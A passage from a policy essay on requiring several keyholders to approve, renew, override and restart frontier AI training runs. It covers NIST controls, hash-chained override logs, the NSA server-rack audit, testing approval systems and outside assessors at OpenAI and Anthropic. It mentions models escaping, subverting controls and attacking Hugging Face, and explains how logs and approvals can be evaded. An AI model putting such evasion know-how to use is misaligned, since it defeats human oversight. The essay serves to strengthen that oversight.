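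In the invented case, the approval expires on day 30, when the run has used about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Renewal lets the keyholders reassess the model, since dangerous abilities may emerge only during development, as OpenAI found with Astra. The team asks for renewal on day 23 with fresh test results, but only the outsider and the head of safety have signed by the deadline. The run pauses until the head of security signs a day later, and the remaining 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations take another 28 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the idle day costs $4.8 million, compared with about $280 million for the whole run.

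### What security standards require

Rules of this kind already exist for computer systems in general. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US government's standards institute, includes a control called dual authorization. The control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorised people to approve certain commands, chosen by each organisation, before a system carries them out. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public safety depends on an immediate response. The risk of delay is a good reason to let any one keyholder pause a training run, but require three to restart it.

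A related NIST control, *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, comes closer to what a training run needs. It requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change to selected parts of a system. They must have enough expertise to tell whether the proposed change correctly implements the approved one, and they are accountable for the change. Citibank's three reviewers would not have met the expertise requirement, because none of them knew which fields kept the principal in the bank.

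CSF Tools' *AC-3* shows that dual authorization is not in any of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls that organisations start from. A stricter NIST publication, on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, includes it for "critical or sensitive" operations, as quoted in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*. An AI company could adopt any of these controls for its training jobs and still appoint two people who report to the same boss, see the same evidence and stand to earn the same bonus.

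*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, addresses a different danger, the theft of a trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). It sets out five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A company could reach level 5 while a single executive decided which models to train, but the scale is still useful for judging how well to protect the keys. For example, storing keys on ordinary office laptops will not stop a foreign intelligence service that wants to start or alter a run.

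OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines specify who reviews a training run. According to 日本時事新聞, its November 2026 safeguards cover how to contain and stop a model. A full standard for multi-key approval would have to combine the two, so that the containment system also checked the reviewers' signatures.

### Delay, leaks, responsibility and competition

The invented run lost one day out of 59. AI companies already accept larger losses for safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which on a 58-day run would equal nearly 12 days of computing. The review before the start wastes even less computing time, provided the company schedules it early and uses the chips for something else until then. But real reviews may go less smoothly, and a week of idle time would cost about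 $34 million.

Leaks are a more serious worry, because an outside keyholder needs to see confidential evidence. But OpenAI's November agreements already offer outside assessors access to unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs, and METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, according to Mowshowitz. He welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

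A keyholder may even pose less risk to secrets than an assessor, because assessors publish their findings. Apollo Research, another of the four, is to write two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. A keyholder can give the company a yes or no and explain the reasons privately to its board. Spies would still target keyholders, who should therefore read the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

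With five keyholders, each may assume that the others have checked, which Sagan called shirking. A long list of signatures can also make it hard to blame anyone afterwards. Making each keyholder answerable for a named part of the evidence would help, as would keeping the leader of the run responsible for the whole. The company should judge keyholders on whether they examined the evidence and recorded their doubts. If it punished them whenever a run went wrong, they would learn to refuse everything or, like the missile officers at Malmstrom, to hide their errors.

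Competition is the hardest objection to answer. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued around the end of November 2026 that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and it described its own pause in training as a competitive disadvantage. It proposed that all developers show that their safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability. It did not specify where the first level should be or how a company would pass the check.

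A few days' delay is unlikely to decide such a race, but a refusal might. If one company's keyholders block a run and a rival with weaker safeguards carries out a similar one, the world may be no safer. The refusal would still prevent any harm the first company's model might have done during training, and the keyholders could warn others by explaining their reasons. Companies could adopt shared rules without sharing keyholders, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of refusing. Until they do, keyholders will be strongly tempted to sign because they know a rival may train a similar model anyway.

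## Requirements for overrides, logs and audits

A company that feels pressure from a rival may bypass its keyholders, if it can, rather than persuade them. The easiest way to do so is to use an override, which permits action without the normal approvals. An override that keeps a training run going needs much stricter rules than an emergency stop.

### Stopping a run and keeping one going

One person should be able to stop a run without asking anyone first. In the invented run, a needless two-hour pause costs $400,000. If an escape would do $100 million of damage, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.4%, so the person on duty should not have to prove that one is happening.

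A nervous or malicious employee could halt run after run, so the company should log every stop. But it should not punish honest false alarms, because staff who fear blame will explain alerts away. Restarting a run should require the keyholders' signatures, or a manager could reverse the stop within a minute. Some keyholders have to be on call, because people will hesitate to stop a run if restarting it usually takes a week.

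It is hard to think of a good reason to start a run without approval, so a company could simply forbid overrides for starting. Continuing a run is occasionally different. The security team might be tracing an intruder who would notice a sudden halt, or a disaster might cut off several keyholders on the day an approval expires. For such cases the rules could be:

- Two people must agree to the override, and one must come from outside the training team.
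- The override covers one named run and leaves every safeguard switched on.
- It ends after 24 hours, and the same two people cannot renew it.
- All the keyholders hear about it at once, and any of them can end it.
- Someone who had no part in granting it reviews it within a week.

Rules this strict may tempt staff to avoid the official route. The best protection is to keep the normal rules workable. A company that needs a third override in a year for the same reason should probably change the rule it keeps overriding. Norwegian hospitals left such rules in place, and self-authorisation became routine.

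### What an override record contains

Suppose the company in the invented run had used an override on day 30 instead of pausing until the third keyholder signed.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who | Requested by the vice-president leading the run, agreed by the duty security officer |
| What | The run continues with its existing settings, and no new tools or data |
| Reason | The head of security has not replied to the renewal request |
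| Evidence | Two signatures, the latest sandbox test, copies of the messages sent |
| Duration | 24 hours from the expiry on day 30 |
| Notified | All five keyholders and the board's safety committee, within 15 minutes |
| Later verdict | Unjustified: the head of security replied on day 27 and asked for a missing test result |

The last field matters most here because the reason given was false. The head of security had answered and was waiting for evidence. A reviewer who only read the record would have accepted the reason, but a phone call to the head of security would have shown it was false. The reviewer should therefore always talk to the keyholder whose approval was missing.

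Ruling that a review does not apply has the same effect as overriding it, as the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo illustrates, so these rulings belong in the same log as overrides. Each ruling should name one model or run, give the reasoning in writing and expire. Auditors can then sample rulings from the log and ask someone independent whether each run really was exempt.

### How a log can expose a deletion

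An administrator with enough access to an ordinary database could delete the record of an embarrassing override. A hash-chained log makes such a deletion detectable. The log is append-only, meaning people may add entries but not change or remove old ones, and it uses the same kind of fingerprints (hashes) as the description of an approved run.

1. The system writes the first entry and calculates its fingerprint.
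2. The second entry includes the first one's fingerprint. Its own fingerprint therefore depends on both entries, and each later fingerprint depends on everything before it.
3. The system sends every new fingerprint to several outside holders, such as an assessor and an audit firm. They cannot read the entry from its fingerprint, so the company reveals no secrets.
4. An auditor later recalculates the whole chain and compares the results with the outside copies.

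A toy version shows why this works. Let each entry be the length of an override in hours, and let the entries be 12, 48 and 6. To get each fingerprint, multiply the previous one by 7, add the hours and keep the last three digits. Starting from 100:

- 100 × 7 + 12 = 712, so the first fingerprint is 712.
- 712 × 7 + 48 = 5032, so the second is 032.
- 32 × 7 + 6 = 230, so the third is 230.

Now somebody deletes the 48-hour override and recalculates the rest. The 6-hour entry then follows 712, so its value becomes 990, the last three digits of 712 × 7 + 6 = 4990. The company's own copy looks consistent, but the outside holders still have the original value, 230.

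With this toy rule, a cheat could change the 6 to 246 and still get 230. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces fingerprints 256 binary digits long. Cryptographers designed these functions to make such a match infeasible to find.

A mismatch shows that somebody altered the log but does not restore the missing entry, so the company also needs a full backup that the same administrator cannot reach. Someone could delete an entry before its fingerprint is sent. To prevent that, the job software could refuse to act on an override until at least one outside holder confirms receiving the fingerprint. The holders should also compare fingerprints occasionally, in case the company is keeping two versions of the log.

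The chain does not verify that entries are true. A false entry such as "The head of security has not replied" would remain in the log unchanged. The chain also does not include events that nobody entered. If an engineer uses an administrator's account to start a job without an override, every fingerprint will still match.

OpenAI's guidelines already require tamper-proof records of what models do in training, but an approval log would have to record people's decisions. The guidelines also call for the company to publish its findings after investigating a serious case of misalignment, and to inform affected outsiders as soon as possible. A company could do something similar for overrides, as ICANN did for its exceptions. If the details were confidential, it could publish a short notice with the log entry's fingerprint, which would stop it from substituting a milder version later.

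### The NSA's unlocked server racks

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked classified documents to the press. The agency responded with 40 security measures called "Secure-the-Net". One required two people for any access to data centres and machine rooms. In June 2015 the NSA told the intelligence committees in Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40.

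Congress asked for an independent check, and the DoD Inspector General's auditors examined seven measures that they considered especially important. *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reports that the NSA had fully implemented two, partly implemented two (including two-person access), and not effectively carried out the other three.

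The auditors visited four sites, where they read procedures and logs, interviewed managers and tried to open the server racks. They found unlocked racks and other unsecured equipment in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. The agency also had no guidance on managing the keys. Requiring two people to enter together gives less protection if either of them can open any rack once inside.

The paperwork was no more reliable. The NSA recorded that it had completed a measure to reduce the number of users with special access to its systems. But it had not known how many such users there were, because it had kept count in a manual spreadsheet that it no longer had. After it removed some users' access and made them reapply, the number rose steadily. Officials sometimes declared a measure complete before writing the internal report on it.

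The NSA called its progress "a good news story" and said it had put urgent action ahead of planning because of the leak. It also objected that no organisation can remove all risk from insiders. The DoD Inspector General agreed but kept the findings because the NSA could have done more. The auditors did not choose the sites at random, so the result of three out of four can't be generalised to the whole agency, and the released version leaves out many details. Still, anyone who relied on the agency's progress reports would have been misled about measures that the auditors could easily check in person, such as whether a rack door was locked.

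### Testing approvals on a training cluster

An auditor can start by comparing the approvals with what the chips did. Suppose a company has 150,000 chips, and its usage records for 30 days show 106 million chip-hours of work. The approved frontier run accounts for 72 million and registered small experiments for 30 million. The remaining 4 million are less than 4% of the total, but at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip they come to 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The auditor should get the usage records from a team that does not start training jobs. Electricity bills offer a rough check on the records, though they might not reveal a gap as small as 4%.

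This comparison finds an unapproved run only after it has begun. To see whether the software would block one, the auditor can submit a harmless job, for example one that multiplies random numbers for a minute but has the description of a frontier run. The job should fail in each of these conditions:

- It has no signatures, or one fewer than the rule requires.
- Its signatures have expired.
- Its signatures are valid but belong to a different version of the code.
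- The approval system is switched off.
- Someone submits it from an administrator's account.

Software usually behaves the same way each time, so one attempt per condition is informative until somebody changes the software. xAI's July 2025 problem with Grok, for example, began with an update that brought old code back into use. The auditor should repeat the tests, unannounced, after every significant update. A senior security officer should know about the tests so that nobody mistakes the auditor for an attacker.

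Keyholders are less consistent than software, so testing them takes many more attempts. The auditor can send them requests with a deliberate flaw, such as a sandbox test run on the wrong version of the code, and count how many they approve. These requests must be unable to launch anything even if they are approved.

Suppose the keyholders refuse 20 out of 20 such requests. If their long-run approval rate for similar requests is p, the chance of 20 refusals in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.14. The 95% upper bound on the approval rate is therefore still about 14%, or one flawed request in seven.

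| Result of the test | 95% upper bound on the approval rate |
|---|---|
| 20 refused, none approved | 14% |
| 19 refused, one approved | 22% |
| 59 refused, none approved | 5% |
| 299 refused, none approved | 1% |

A company with five frontier runs a year cannot hide 20 fake run requests among the real ones, let alone 299. It could more easily hide flawed requests among renewals and changes to safeguards, which come up more often, but the result would then mostly apply to those decisions. The result would also depend on which flaws the auditor thought of, and keyholders might miss subtler ones more often.

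Some keyholders will resent being deceived by their own company, and one might dismiss a real request as a test. The company should therefore tell them in advance that tests will happen, but not when. This warning will probably make them read requests more carefully, which will improve the measured rate. But if they cannot tell a test from a real request, they have reason to take the same care with both.

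### What to count between audits

Several figures can reveal a decline before the next audit, but each can mislead.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per 100 approvals | A steady rise | New work that the rules do not fit |
| Rulings that no review is needed | Many from one team | The team does mostly small experiments |
| Time spent per review | Ten minutes on a long safety case | The keyholder had read earlier drafts |
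| Refusals and demands for changes | None in a year | Teams fix problems before they ask |
| Time from a serious alert to a stop | More than 30 minutes | Staff showed that the alert was false |
| Overrides later judged unjustified | None in a year | The overrides were all sound |

Overrides will usually be few, so their rate can rise by chance. For example, a company might record five overrides one year and nine the next, with the same number of approvals each year. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, the 14 overrides would split at least that unevenly towards the second year about one time in five. The company will learn more from reading all 14 records than from calculating the rate.

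Tying bonuses to these measures would also be a mistake. A keyholder who needed two refusals a year would find something trivial to refuse, and one who had to spend three hours on each review could leave the document open on a screen. The measures are more useful for deciding which reviews to audit first.

### What outside assessors can see now

Most outside testing used to happen just before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on procedures that outsiders can check only from inside the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

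Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access, with no veto over publication of their risk analysis"), reports that the team has six members and that their access to tools and systems is close to that of the company's own risk assessors. An approval system needs the kind of test METR ran in earlier work, when a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

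The first large assessment under the new access instead examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had a right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and did so.

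A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full text. Anthropic refused in a letter of December 4 (White 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) because the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne 2026, a letter with the same title).

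Anthropic's worry about competitors is reasonable for evidence about research speed, but applies much less to an audit of approvals. A company could publish whether an unapproved test job started, or how many overrides it granted last year, without helping a rival build anything.

OpenAI's agreements give its four assessors narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16) presents the agreements as a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found that they fall short of Altman's promise. The terms below come partly from the assessors' announcements (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*) and partly from Mowshowitz.

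| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert controls in training, tests and internal use (six people, four months) | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests (six weeks) | OpenAI decides on further access, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
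| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The restriction on internal-only models is a problem for anyone interested in training, because a model in training is not yet public. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above management will see them. Transluce will also disclose which access requests OpenAI turned down.

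These projects mainly study how models behave and whether monitoring works. None of the four assessors has announced a test of whether a run can start without the leaders' approval. Transluce comes closest, because it may read safety case documents and many records from past training runs. If it also had the dates of the leaders' decisions, it could check whether the approvals came before the runs.

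The White House accord could be another opportunity to introduce requirements for overrides, logs and audits. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary safety commitments, and they later agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

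The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. But the January standards are a convenient place to specify who may override a missing approval and for how long, and the new auditors could then test that rule. If the standards are vague, the auditors will have little to test, even with good access.

### Whether the law reaches training approvals

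Neither California nor the EU requires several people to approve a training run. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act goes slightly further than the Act. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable.

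OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet these rules, but the framework mainly covers deployed models, so a model whose training is only planned would fall outside it. An override log might still matter legally, since investigators could ask for it after an incident.

OpenAI may face a more direct obligation. When it restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that left its non-profit parent in control of safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, argues that the commitments cover how OpenAI tested and supervised the models that attacked Hugging Face, and how quickly it resumed training afterwards. If it is right, the non-profit's board would be accountable for a decision to restart a run. The commitments do not bind any other company.
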